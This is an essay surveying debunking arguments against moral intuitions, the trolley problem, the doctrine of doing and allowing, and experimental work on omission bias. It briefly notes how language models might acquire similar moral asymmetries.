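# Debunking arguments against fast moral intuitions, and whether language models share human moral asymmetries

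## Moral intuitions, asymmetries and the idea of debunking

Debunking arguments in ethics challenge a moral belief by looking at how people come to hold it. Their best-known targets are quick judgements about killing and saving people. Philosophers and psychologists mostly elicit these judgements with stories about a runaway trolley.

In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, a bystander stands on a bridge over the line next to a very large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path, which will kill him. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) reports that most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of the push. The higher approval for the switch is very stable, but the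 size of the gap varies. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports higher approval for the switch in every country covered, though about half of the self-selected online respondents endorsed the push.

The puzzle goes back to a 1967 paper on abortion by Philippa Foot. She compared a tram driver who must run down either five men or one with a judge who can save five hostages by having an innocent man executed. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander and added the case of the man on the footbridge. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that the problem proper requires two cases that involve the same harms but that most people judge differently.

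A simpler pair of cases compares killing with letting die. One man holds another's head under water until he drowns. A second man sees a stranger drowning and has a life preserver within reach, but does not throw it. One person dies in each case, yet most people think the first man did something worse. According to the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Killing and letting die* (2001), this is obvious to common sense, since people who give nothing to famine relief may feel somewhat guilty but do not think of themselves as murderers. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the first man is presumably malicious and the second may only be a coward. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) insisted that the two cases must be exactly alike except that one involves killing and the other letting die, since otherwise another difference may explain people's judgments.

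A moral intuition is a moral judgement about a case that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Some philosophers hold that the intuition is the judgement itself, while others hold that it is a separate state of mind on which the judgement rests, much as the judgement that an apple is red rests on seeing the apple. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, leaves the dispute open, because experimenters collect judgements whichever view is correct. An intuition in this sense need not be emotional, and it may be right or wrong.

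A moral asymmetry is a difference in how people judge two cases whose outcomes are equally good or bad. They may permit one act but not the other, as with the switch and the push, or think both are wrong but one is worse, as with the two drownings.

### Four contrasts

The idea that killing is worse than letting die may explain the asymmetry between the drownings, but it cannot explain the one between the trolley cases, because both bystanders face the same choice between killing one person and letting five die. Thomson (1985) concluded in *The Trolley Problem* that "kill" and "let die" are too blunt to solve the problem. This literature uses four contrasts, which are easy to confuse because pushing someone off a bridge falls on the more troubling side of all four.

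The act/omission distinction is between doing something and not doing it, such as throwing the switch and leaving it alone. The doing/allowing distinction is between causing a harm and failing to prevent it, and its main instance is killing and letting die. The two distinctions usually coincide, but according to Foot, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it rather than merely allowing something else to spoil it, so his omission counts as doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also gives Jonathan Bennett's example of an act that seems only to allow harm, in which a would-be benefactor phones her attorney to cancel a direct debit and a starving child dies for want of the money. Philosophers dispute both classifications.

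Thomson observes that if the driver of a runaway trolley does nothing, he drives it into the five people on the track and kills them, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone kills nobody. The driver therefore chooses between killing five and killing one, while the bystander chooses between letting five die and killing one. This difference matters for interpreting the brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene's group, on which much of the debunking debate is based. Berker notes that these studies tested only the driver's version, though summaries of them often don't specify which version participants saw.

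The most familiar hard case is a doctor who switches off a ventilator. This is an act, but on what Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls the Standard View, the doctor allows the patient to die and does not kill. Few people would say the same of a man who pulls away the safety net from under an enemy who has just jumped from a burning building, although he too has only removed a protection against death. Jeff McMahan, who devised the safety-net example, proposes that withdrawing a protection is letting die only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either needs more from that person to keep working or has not yet begun to work.

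Not all philosophers accept McMahan's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some count every such removal as doing, others count every one as allowing, and a third group puts removals in a category of their own. We can therefore say only that removing the ventilator is an act that may count as letting die.

The distinction between means and side effect separates harm that someone uses to reach a goal from harm that the person foresees but does not use. The doctrine of double effect gives this distinction moral weight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) states it, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of a good result even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same result. Thomson's test is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent starts. If the agent could still save the five, the agent was not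 using him. The bystander at the switch passes this test, since an empty side track would serve even better, but the bystander on the footbridge fails because nothing would stop the trolley without the large man.

Thomson then changed the switch case so that the side track loops back to the main line. In this loop case, the trolley would come back and hit the five if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander throws a switch as before, but saving the five now depends on the man being there. Some people feel more uncomfortable about the loop case than about the original. Thomson thought a little extra track could not make a major moral difference.

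The same contrast is independent of the distinction between doing and allowing. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune allows a death and uses it to get the money. A motorist who swerves away from a crowd and hits one pedestrian kills someone, but gains nothing from the pedestrian's presence.

Personal force is harming someone with the direct force of one's own muscles, as in a push. Greene and colleagues, who introduced the term, distinguished it from closeness and touch. Pushing a man with a pole involves personal force even if the pusher never touches him. Shooting him does not, because an explosion drives the bullet. Nor does releasing a lever that drops a weight on him, because gravity moves the weight. Their test cases separate personal force from the use of a victim as a means. In one, a switch opens a trap door under the man on the footbridge, so his body still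 stops the trolley but nobody pushes him. In another, a rescuer running along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley collides with a man and knocks him to his death. The rescuer harms the man with personal force, but the harm does not help divert the trolley.

Set side by side, the cases sort as follows.

| Case | Act or omission | Doing or allowing | Means or side effect | Personal force |
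|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander throws the switch | act | doing | side effect | no |
| Bystander throws the switch, looped track | act | doing | means (disputed) | no |
| Bystander pushes the man off the footbridge | act | doing | means | yes |
| Bystander drops him through a trap door | act | doing | means | no |
| Rescuer knocks a man off while running to the switch | act | doing | side effect | yes |
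| Driver sits still to spare the one, and hits the five | omission | doing | side effect | no |
| Doctor unplugs one patient to free the ventilator for five | act | allowing (disputed) | side effect | no |
| Heir lets a child drown for the inheritance | omission | allowing | means | no |

Moral theories disagree about whether any of these columns matters. Consequentialism is the view that only the goodness of outcomes makes acts right or wrong, so it makes no moral difference how two equally good outcomes came about. On most versions of the view, the bystander must throw the switch. Deontology is the family of views on which some ways of bringing about a good outcome are wrong even when no better outcome is available. Deontologists typically condemn the push, but they need not think that all four contrasts matter, or agree on which ones do. Thomson doubted that using a person as a means explains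 the difference between the cases, and appealed to the victim's rights instead.

Psychologists also use "consequentialist" and "deontological" to label verdicts, which can mislead. Berker points out that Greene calls a judgement "characteristically consequentialist" when basic consequentialist principles easily justify it. Approval of diverting the trolley gets that label, even though nearly all deontologists approve when the driver diverts it. The label is therefore weak evidence of a person's moral outlook.

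### What debunking is

In everyday speech, debunking a claim often means proving it wrong, as when someone debunks astrology by showing that its predictions fail. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, distinguish this from the sense used here, in which debunking a belief removes the grounds for it but leaves open whether it is true.

They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose a woman is sure that King John of England died in 1216, and then learns that her certainty comes entirely from a pill that plants this belief. Learning this does not show that the date is wrong, and in fact it is right. But the pill would have made her just as sure of 1216 whatever the true date had been, so her certainty is no evidence. She should suspend judgement until she finds some other reason to believe it, such as reading the date in a history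 book. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses support because of how it was formed, and it can apply to a true belief as easily as to a false one.

Applied to moral intuitions, the common form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The judgement is produced by X.
2. X does not track moral truth.
3. So the judgement lends little support to what it affirms.

X tracks moral truth, roughly, if it tends to produce the judgement that an act is wrong when the act is wrong, and not otherwise. In a simple debunking argument about the footbridge case, X is sensitivity to personal force. On this argument, people condemn the push because it requires muscular force, but whether a killing requires muscular force has no bearing on whether it is wrong. Their condemnation therefore gives little reason to think that the push is wrong. Personal force would then be a morally irrelevant factor,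 a feature that changes a judgement but gives no moral reason for the change. Other versions challenge the source of the judgement instead of focusing on features of the case, for example by tracing the judgement to natural selection, which favours judgements that help survival whether or not they are true.

The first premise has to be a strong psychological claim. Kumar and May require X to be the main basis of the belief. If X only slightly influences a judgement that also rests on sound considerations, the argument may lower confidence a little, but the belief still has some justification.

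Experiments alone cannot establish the second premise, because it is a claim about what matters morally. Kumar and May illustrate this with racial bias. Suppose research showed that unconscious associations with skin colour drive judgements about how blameworthy a defendant is. The finding would undermine those judgements only when combined with the premise that race by itself has no bearing on blame. The argument would work because hardly anyone disputes that premise. The premise that personal force is morally irrelevant is less secure, and the same claim about the difference between doing and allowing is even less secure, because many philosophers hold that this difference matters a great deal. Kumar and May's general test is that the moral premise should be more plausible than the belief it is used to challenge.

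A successful debunking argument can also support one moral view over its rivals without proving it. If two beliefs conflict and one turns out to have no good basis, the other gains support. This is how an argument about what causes people's reaction to a push can become an argument for consequentialism.

Researchers now put the same pairs of cases to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces more text. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then train it further, usually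 to behave as an assistant, using sample conversations that show good replies and ratings of its own replies. The result is called a fine-tuned model. Either stage could introduce a moral asymmetry, since the text contains many human moral verdicts, including those in philosophers' papers on trolley cases, and the later training favours some answers over others. The word "intuition" fits people better than language models because it refers to what comes to mind without conscious reasoning. "Asymmetry" can be used for both, because it requires only a difference between the answers to two cases.

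## Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

The debunker's premise that killing and letting die do not differ morally conflicts with the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, states the doctrine as the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the difference does not matter morally, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing civilians where that would minimise the deaths in a war. There should also be an outcry over the millions of children whom the rich could save from malnutrition and measles.

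Woollard introduces the doctrine with two cases about Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get out of its way. Bob could stop the boulder with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor. In Push, the boulder is blocking the only road to the hospital. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although in both cases he acts to save his own life and Victor dies.

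### Rachels's bathtub

The best-known argument against the doctrine also uses a pair of cases. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Smith will gain a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones would also gain from his own cousin's death and plans to kill him the same way, but as Jones enters the bathroom, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

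Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. What Smith did is no worse than what Jones did.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, what Smith did would be worse.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels defends the verdict that the two men behaved equally badly by imagining Jones pleading that he only stood there and watched. If letting die were less bad in itself, this plea should excuse Jones at least partly, and Rachels thinks it doesn't excuse him at all. He also argues that people think killing is worse in itself because most killings they read about in newspapers are terrible, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors with humane motives. He thinks people then attribute the effect of these motives to the difference between killing and letting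 die. This is a small debunking argument, since it traces a belief to an unrepresentative sample of cases.

Scott Hill denies that the cases match. Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, whereas Smith's cousin was in no danger, so Smith could not merely let him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him instead of leaving him to drown. Hill judges this worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But this man may also seem worse because his motive is different, since he evidently wants to do the killing himself.

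Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. This reply will not persuade readers who lack that intuition.

Shelly Kagan's objection works even if the cases match and the two men are equally bad. He objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to killing and letting die in general, because this assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every matched pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan traces this to what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its features. If badness is such a sum, and killing contributes some amount *k* to it, then replacing a letting die with a killing always adds *k*, whatever the motive or excuse,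 so a single matched pair with no difference in badness would prove that *k* is zero.

Kagan asks why the features should be added rather than, say, multiplied. If *k* multiplies some other feature, it has no effect where that feature is zero but may have a large effect elsewhere. Wholes often differ in value from the sum of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individuals. Kagan uses the term "additive fallacy" for assuming without argument that moral features add up.

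He also points out that matched pairs give conflicting results. In Push and Non-Interpose, which are close to a matched pair, the killing seems much worse. If every such pair proved something about killing in general, killing would be both worse in itself and not worse. But one matched pair in which killing really is worse is enough to show that the difference between killing and letting die sometimes matters, while one pair in which it is no worse cannot show that the difference never matters. The bathtub cases alone therefore do not establish the debunker's premise. Push and Non-Interpose support the other side only if people's reactions to them are trustworthy, which a debunker will dispute.

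Warren Quinn offers a reason why the difference might disappear in the bathroom case. He takes the doctrine to be about how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is without any. For example, people have a right that neither the police nor other citizens enter their homes without permission. Police entry takes less to justify, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Smith and Jones have no justification, so comparing them cannot show whether killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. Bob has a serious reason, his own survival, and most people think it justifies letting die but not killing.

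### What the difference consists in

Many philosophers think that nobody can settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it before knowing what the distinction is, a point Woollard (2024) stresses in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*. Defining doing harm as causing it is not enough, because neglect can also cause harm, as when houseplants die because their owner failed to water them.

The hardest cases involve removing a protection against harm. A doctor who unplugs one patient to free the ventilator for five seems to allow a death, while an enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net from under a falling man seems to kill him. In another case, an accountant is about to donate a tenth of a client's income, through a misunderstanding, to save lives in a poor village, and the client phones to stop him. The client, like the doctor, seems only to allow deaths.

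Foot distinguishes four ways an agent can be related to the sequence of events that leads to a harm. The agent may initiate the sequence, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier, or forbear to prevent it. Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing are ways of allowing it. This gives the expected answer for the ventilator and the donation, but on the usual reading of Foot, it also implies that the enemy who removes the net merely allows a death.

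Samuel Rickless accepts that result. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts the reaction, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would seem only to allow the one to die. This explanation is harder to apply to a case in which an executioner pulls a lever, a trap door opens, and a man with a noose around his neck falls. Pulling the lever only removes a barrier, yet it is clearly killing. Rickless replies that nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so the executioner starts a new sequence of events.

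Quinn looks at whichever of the agent's contributions most directly explains the harm. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. The action can also be that of an object that serves the agent's purposes. Suppose a train passenger could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he needs it to take him to some drowning people. Quinn thinks the passenger kills, because the train is acting for him. If he had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only be letting the person die. Quinn counts every removal of a barrier as doing harm, which fits the net case but not the donation case.

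Jonathan Bennett distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by comparing the ways an agent could have moved, rather than by using the concept of action. Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have moved at the time would not have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm because almost any other movement would have spared it, while someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows harm, since almost any other movement would also have left it there. Like Quinn, Bennett treats removing a barrier as doing harm.

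Bennett's test gives strange results when the outcome depends on whether someone keeps still. Suppose that if Henry stays still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would prevent this, so on the test Henry does harm by staying still, although he seems only to let Bill die. Suppose instead that any movement will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion. If Henry waves an arm, then on the test he only allows Bill's death, although he seems to kill him.

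Bennett replied that keeping still is almost never the only way to produce a result, so people wrongly infer that whoever keeps still is allowing the result. He also described an agent who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. If he stays there, she will suffocate, and staying looks like killing.

Frances Howard-Snyder offers a counterexample that doesn't involve keeping still. An assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot Victor if the first hesitates. Most of the things the first assassin could have done would have led to Victor's death anyway, so by Bennett's test he merely allows it. Bennett tried describing the outcome as Victor's death at a particular moment, but Howard-Snyder changed the story so that the second assassin's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment.

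Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and asks which facts belong to them. In Push, the boulder's rolling is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while the absence of a wall is a relevant background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows it if all the relevant facts about his behaviour are background conditions. Positive facts, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling, can be part of a sequence. Negative facts, such as the fact that no wall stands in its way, are normally only background conditions, and so is any fact that matters only through a negative fact.

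Suppose Bob's car happens to be between the boulder and Victor, and Bob drives it away. His driving matters to Victor's death only because the car is no longer there, so he allows the death. But if the car is Victor's, Woollard thinks Bob does harm. She therefore adds that the absence of a barrier is part of the sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim, but not if it belongs to the agent.

This addition handles a case that McMahan's rule about withdrawn protections seems to get wrong. Suppose the interest on someone's savings has fed the village for over a year. The aid is already working and needs nothing more from the saver, so under McMahan's rule, withdrawing the money counts as doing harm. Yet withdrawing it still seems to be allowing harm because, Woollard argues, the money belongs to the saver.

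A thing belongs to a person, in her sense, if it is for that person's use because of some relationship other than need. A rented car belongs to the renter in this sense, but a hospital ventilator that a patient is using because he needs it presumably doesn't belong to the patient, so a doctor who unplugs it on the hospital's behalf would allow him to die. If the patient had bought the machine, it would belong to him, and unplugging it would count as doing harm. The firefighter's net belongs neither to the falling man nor to his enemy, so the rule needs a further clause to cover it.

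| | The ventilator | The donation | The net |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it seems | allowing | allowing | doing |
| Foot | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Quinn | doing | doing | doing |
| Bennett | doing | doing | doing |
| Woollard | allowing, if the machine is the hospital's | allowing | depends on whose net it is |

Woollard's account comes closest to common reactions, but it has problems too. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that the account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. The account also makes the distinction depend on who has a claim to what, which is already partly a moral question. Woollard thinks the distinction should depend on this, because she sees it as fundamentally about whether one person intrudes on another.

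### Why the difference might matter

Foot and Quinn both defend the doctrine by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to aid. Foot holds that interfering with someone usually needs more justification than withholding help.

Quinn tries to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose we may kill a man whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose. His wishes about his own body then never matter, because the comparison of gains and losses alone settles whether we may kill him. Quinn concludes that his body would belong to the community and not to him. Howard-Snyder objects that this does not show what is special about negative rights, because we could also give people a say by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

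Woollard answers this objection with the idea of imposition. If Bob pushes the boulder onto Victor, Bob's behaviour intrudes on Victor's body. If morality required Bob to give up his car and his life to stop the boulder, Victor's needs would intrude on what belongs to Bob. A person has real authority over something only if it is protected against both kinds of intrusion. A ban on doing harm protects against the first kind, and permission to allow harm protects against the second. But authority over one's body does not include a claim to have others maintain it, so someone who keeps a spare umbrella to himself while another person gets soaked does not infringe that person's authority.

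Neither protection is absolute. Woollard accepts that a driver may have to take a stranger who is having a heart attack to hospital, even if this seriously damages the car. But she thinks authority that disappeared as soon as something important was at stake would be authority in name only. That is why Bob may let Victor die to save himself but may not kill him.

However, the argument shows at most that without some such doctrine, nothing genuinely belongs to anyone, not even a person's own body. Woollard finds that consequence highly implausible, but a committed consequentialist could accept it, or say that bodies belong to people in a weaker sense that is neutral between doing and allowing. She replies that this weaker sense would not properly recognise people's relationship to their own bodies, but whether it would is very close to the original question of whether doing harm is worse than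 allowing it.

Two other defences don't need a theory of ownership. Kamm observes that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help, and she thinks his claim to that life is weaker than his claim to life he would have had anyway. Samuel Scheffler argues that holding oneself to any moral requirement means taking responsibility for one's own conduct, which already means giving special importance to what one does.

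The switch case seems to count against all these defences, because most people think the bystander may kill one person to save five. Derek Parfit used it to argue that a threat's direction gives no reason not to redirect it. Kamm answers with a case in which there are five people on each track. The bystander clearly must not turn the trolley from one group onto the other, but he would be free to do so if killing were no harder to justify than letting die. The difference between killing and letting die therefore still seems to matter, even though the bystander may turn the trolley in the usual switch case.

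Thomson eventually gave up the usual verdict that a bystander may turn the trolley. In 2008 she argued that few people would turn it onto themselves, and that someone who would not do so may not turn it onto a stranger. William Fitzpatrick replied that people may have no duty to sacrifice themselves and still have strong moral reasons to reduce the number of deaths.

### The attacks by Kagan and Unger

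Kagan rejects the inference from the bathtub cases, but he also opposes the doctrine. In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) describes his book as an attack on two beliefs of ordinary morality. One is that there are limits to the sacrifices morality can require of us. The other is that some acts are wrong even when they would promote the overall good.

If either of the two beliefs is wrong, the other may be too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that a duty to die to save two others seems too demanding because of what the person who has it would lose. People who say that morality may permit someone to refuse don't count the deaths of the other two as making that permission too demanding. Some philosophers argue that treating these losses differently relies on the same distinction between what a person actively causes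 and merely allows.

Kagan argues, in part, that attempts to define the difference between doing and allowing harm fail. One proposal is that an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. This gives the right answer for a man who holds another's head under water. But suppose a prince squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, now the king, who refuses and lets him starve. If the king had never existed, the prince would have had the throne and plenty to eat. By this test, the king kills his brother, although he plainly only lets him die.

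Other versions depend on what would have happened if the agent had been absent, or had reacted differently. Howard-Snyder describes a torturer whose colleague would have taken his place if he had stayed at home. By the absence test, the torturer merely allows his victim's death. Kagan finds that the different-reaction test eliminates the distinction. If a bystander who watches Maude drown had reacted differently, by saving her, she would have lived, so the test counts every ordinary case of letting die as a killing. These examples are serious objections to tests of this kind, but not to accounts, such as Foot's and Woollard's, that depend on how the agent's behaviour enters the sequence leading to the harm.

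Bennett reaches a similar moral conclusion from a definition that he accepts. If doing and allowing differ only in how many other movements would have led to the same result, it is hard to see why that number should matter. He thinks people give it weight because it usually goes with how hard the harm was to avoid, which does matter. A person can usually avoid killing by doing almost anything else, while saving someone often takes a specific and demanding action. Bennett sees no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it when both are equally hard to avoid.

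Another objection concerns the remote future. Almost anything a person does will contribute to some unforeseeable harm. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that, if doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should therefore do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm needs the extra justification only when the act, judged in advance, raises someone's risk of harm.

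Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, attacks the ordinary view of failing to help. In his first case, taken from Peter Singer, you are on your way to give a lecture when you pass a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. You could wade in and save the child, though you would muddy your clothes and delay the lecture, but you walk on. Nearly everyone finds this abominable. In Unger's companion case, you receive an appeal from UNICEF by post and throw it away, correctly believing that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send $100. Nearly everyone thinks this isn't wrong at all.

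Preservationists, as Unger calls them, treat both reactions as good evidence about morality and look for a principle that fits them, such as a duty to rescue only certain people. Unger's own view, Liberationism, is that the harsh reaction to the pond is accurate and the lenient reaction to the envelope comes from "distortional dispositions". The influences he discusses include how conspicuous some people's need is and what he calls futility thinking. On this view, throwing the appeal away is seriously wrong and, in the most important respects, at least as bad as leaving the child in the pond.

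Both of Unger's cases involve letting people die, so they cannot show directly that killing is no worse. They still bear on the doctrine, since letting die seems so much less serious than killing partly because people who give nothing to famine relief feel little guilt. If their lack of guilt rests on an illusion, so does at least part of the apparent difference. Unger also argues that people's reactions are partly distorted in cases where some people suffer serious losses so that others can be saved.

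The difference between the two reactions doesn't show which is mistaken. A third view would excuse the person at the pond as well, but Unger dismisses it as repellent. He says openly that he sides with the harsh reaction because he begins from moral claims about how much people owe to others in need, and uses them to decide which reactions to trust. Preservationists would say that we should use the reactions to test the claims.

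Experiments can settle some of the factual questions. They could show whether people's verdicts follow the difficulty of avoiding a harm, as Bennett's explanation suggests, or whether people already think an act wrong when they classify it as doing. It is harder to get from such findings to what matters morally. Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland found in surveys that people treat removing a barrier as a category of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether this settles that it is one, since most writers on the subject accept that common intuitions can be wrong. Rachels, Unger, Quinn and Woollard disagree about what ought to influence people's judgements, but all argue for their answers on moral grounds, and none offers an experiment as sufficient by itself.

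## Which features of a case change people's judgements

Philosophers usually test a principle against their own reactions to cases, while psychologists put the cases to many people and compare the answers. To find out which feature affects people's judgements, psychologists write versions of a story that differ only in that feature. This is hard because acts usually differ from omissions in several ways, and readers fill in what a story leaves out. They may assume, for instance, that someone who acts wants the harm more than someone who stands by.

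An experimenter can show each participant both versions side by side. This makes it clear that everything else is equal, but it may also reveal what the experiment is about. The experimenter can instead show each participant only one version and compare the groups. Psychologists often report the result as *d*, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

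### Acts and omissions

Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to prefer harm by omission to equal or smaller harm by action, or to judge it more leniently. To call this a bias is to assume that the difference between omission and action does not matter morally. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, make this assumption openly and cite Jonathan Bennett in support.

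In the first experiment, 57 students rated how immoral people were in two stories. In one, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. The house salad dressing at dinner contains cayenne. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Ivan orders it unprompted, hoping in both cases that a stomach ache will keep Ivan awake. Thirty-seven students (65%) judged John's silence less bad than his recommendation, and only one judged it worse. In the other story, Ellen wants to protect a driver from her own town who has caused an accident. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or keeps quiet. Thirty-nine students (68%) judged her silence less bad, and none judged it worse. Students who saw a difference rated the two options 1 to 70 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average difference of about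 28.

Of the 26 students who judged John's silence more leniently and gave clear answers about causation, 22 thought he did more to cause the stomach ache by recommending the dressing, and that this justified judging the recommendation more harshly.

Another explanation is that John seems more determined to cheat when he speaks up. In the second experiment, Spranca and colleagues changed the story so that John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Only 10 of these 33 still thought the recommendation was worse, and for Ellen, 5 out of 33 did. Nobody thought the omission was worse. Intention may not fully explain the drop from two thirds to less than a third, because the new versions also left out the outcome and asked for a different kind of answer. But the drop suggests that the first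 experiment overstated how many people distinguish acts from omissions when nothing else differs.

The same students ranked four endings to a story much like the switch case. A train is rolling towards some workmen, and a mechanic called Sam can switch it to another track. Three men are on one track and two are on the other. Of the 32 students who gave usable answers, 21 thought it was worse for Sam to switch the train towards the three than to leave it heading for them, and none thought the reverse. When the train ended up heading for the two, ten students thought better of Sam if he had switched it there, and nine thought better of him if he had left it alone. Only two preferred leaving three men in danger to switching the train towards two. Most students gave some weight to the difference between acting and not acting, but very few let it outweigh an extra life at risk.

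A medical experiment produced a similar pattern. In one case, an infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a procedure that prevents the infection has a 15% chance of causing it. In matching cases, the two risks are swapped. Averaged across both versions, 48 participants rated treatment 16 points lower than doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100. They preferred doing nothing in 19 of the 144 comparisons where it was the more dangerous option, but preferred treatment in only 3 of the 144 where treatment was more dangerous. The preference for doing nothing also appeared when participants imagined being the patient, so it is not only a reluctance to harm others.

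Spranca and colleagues then tried to separate the features that distinguish acts from omissions. In one story, a soldier prevents a radio message from arriving because it would send him on a difficult mission. Some endings differ only in whether the message would have arrived if he had not been there. Of 27 participants, 14 judged him more harshly when the message would have arrived without him, whether they were comparing two acts or two omissions. Physical movement and the presence of another obvious cause of the harm also seemed to matter, though the evidence for each on its own was weaker.

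Another feature that might affect judgements is the number of ways to bring about the harm, on which Bennett bases his account of doing and allowing. In one story, an official wants a friend's prosecution to fail, and either nine of the ten available prosecutors would bungle the case or only one would. Between a fifth and a third of participants in one experiment thought the number of bungling prosecutors made a moral difference, but in a follow-up with 20 participants, no more than one did in either comparison. People do not seem to respond mainly to this number, though Bennett's account may still be correct.

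These experiments all used small groups, and most showed participants the endings side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, published their hypotheses and methods in advance, then repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. When John won the match, participants rated his immorality at an average of 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had stayed silent. Across all the endings, the difference between act and omission was *d* = 0.45 for John and 0.47 for Ellen. With effects of this size, a randomly chosen rating of the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of the omission about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

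Jamison and colleagues estimate the original effects at 1.21 and 1.46, roughly three times as large as those in their replication. But they reconstructed these figures from counts of students who had compared the endings directly, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Their participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more than people who did not act. In Ellen's case, the gap in perceived intention (0.58) was larger than the gap in immorality. Some of the replicated effect may therefore reflect a judgement about what Ellen wanted. Spranca and colleagues had used side-by-side comparison to avoid this problem.

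*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and estimated an overall effect of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval was 0.14 to 0.77, so the average effect could be anything from very small to nearly large. The effect was stronger for judgements of wrongness and blame than for decisions about what to do. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

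The evidence on what makes the effect larger or smaller is less firm. Yeung and colleagues found signs that it depends on whether the agent has a responsible role, whether the harm falls on the agent or on others, what kind of outcome is at stake and how the study is designed, but different statistical models gave different answers. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier poster from the same project, reports that the effect tended to be weaker when the agent was clearly responsible for the victim, when the outcome was not clearly bad, and when each participant saw only one version. According to the poster, the researchers left out trolley dilemmas, so their overall figure describes cases in which acting and not acting affect the same person, and it may not hold for killing one person to save five.

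Bartels (2008) found a different effect of side-by-side comparison. When participants judged two choices together, their approval depended on the total harm and not on whether the agent did the harm or allowed it. This may be because the choices differed in how much harm they caused, so participants could compare the amounts. In the tennis story, the harm was the same, so the only difference to compare was between speaking and staying silent.

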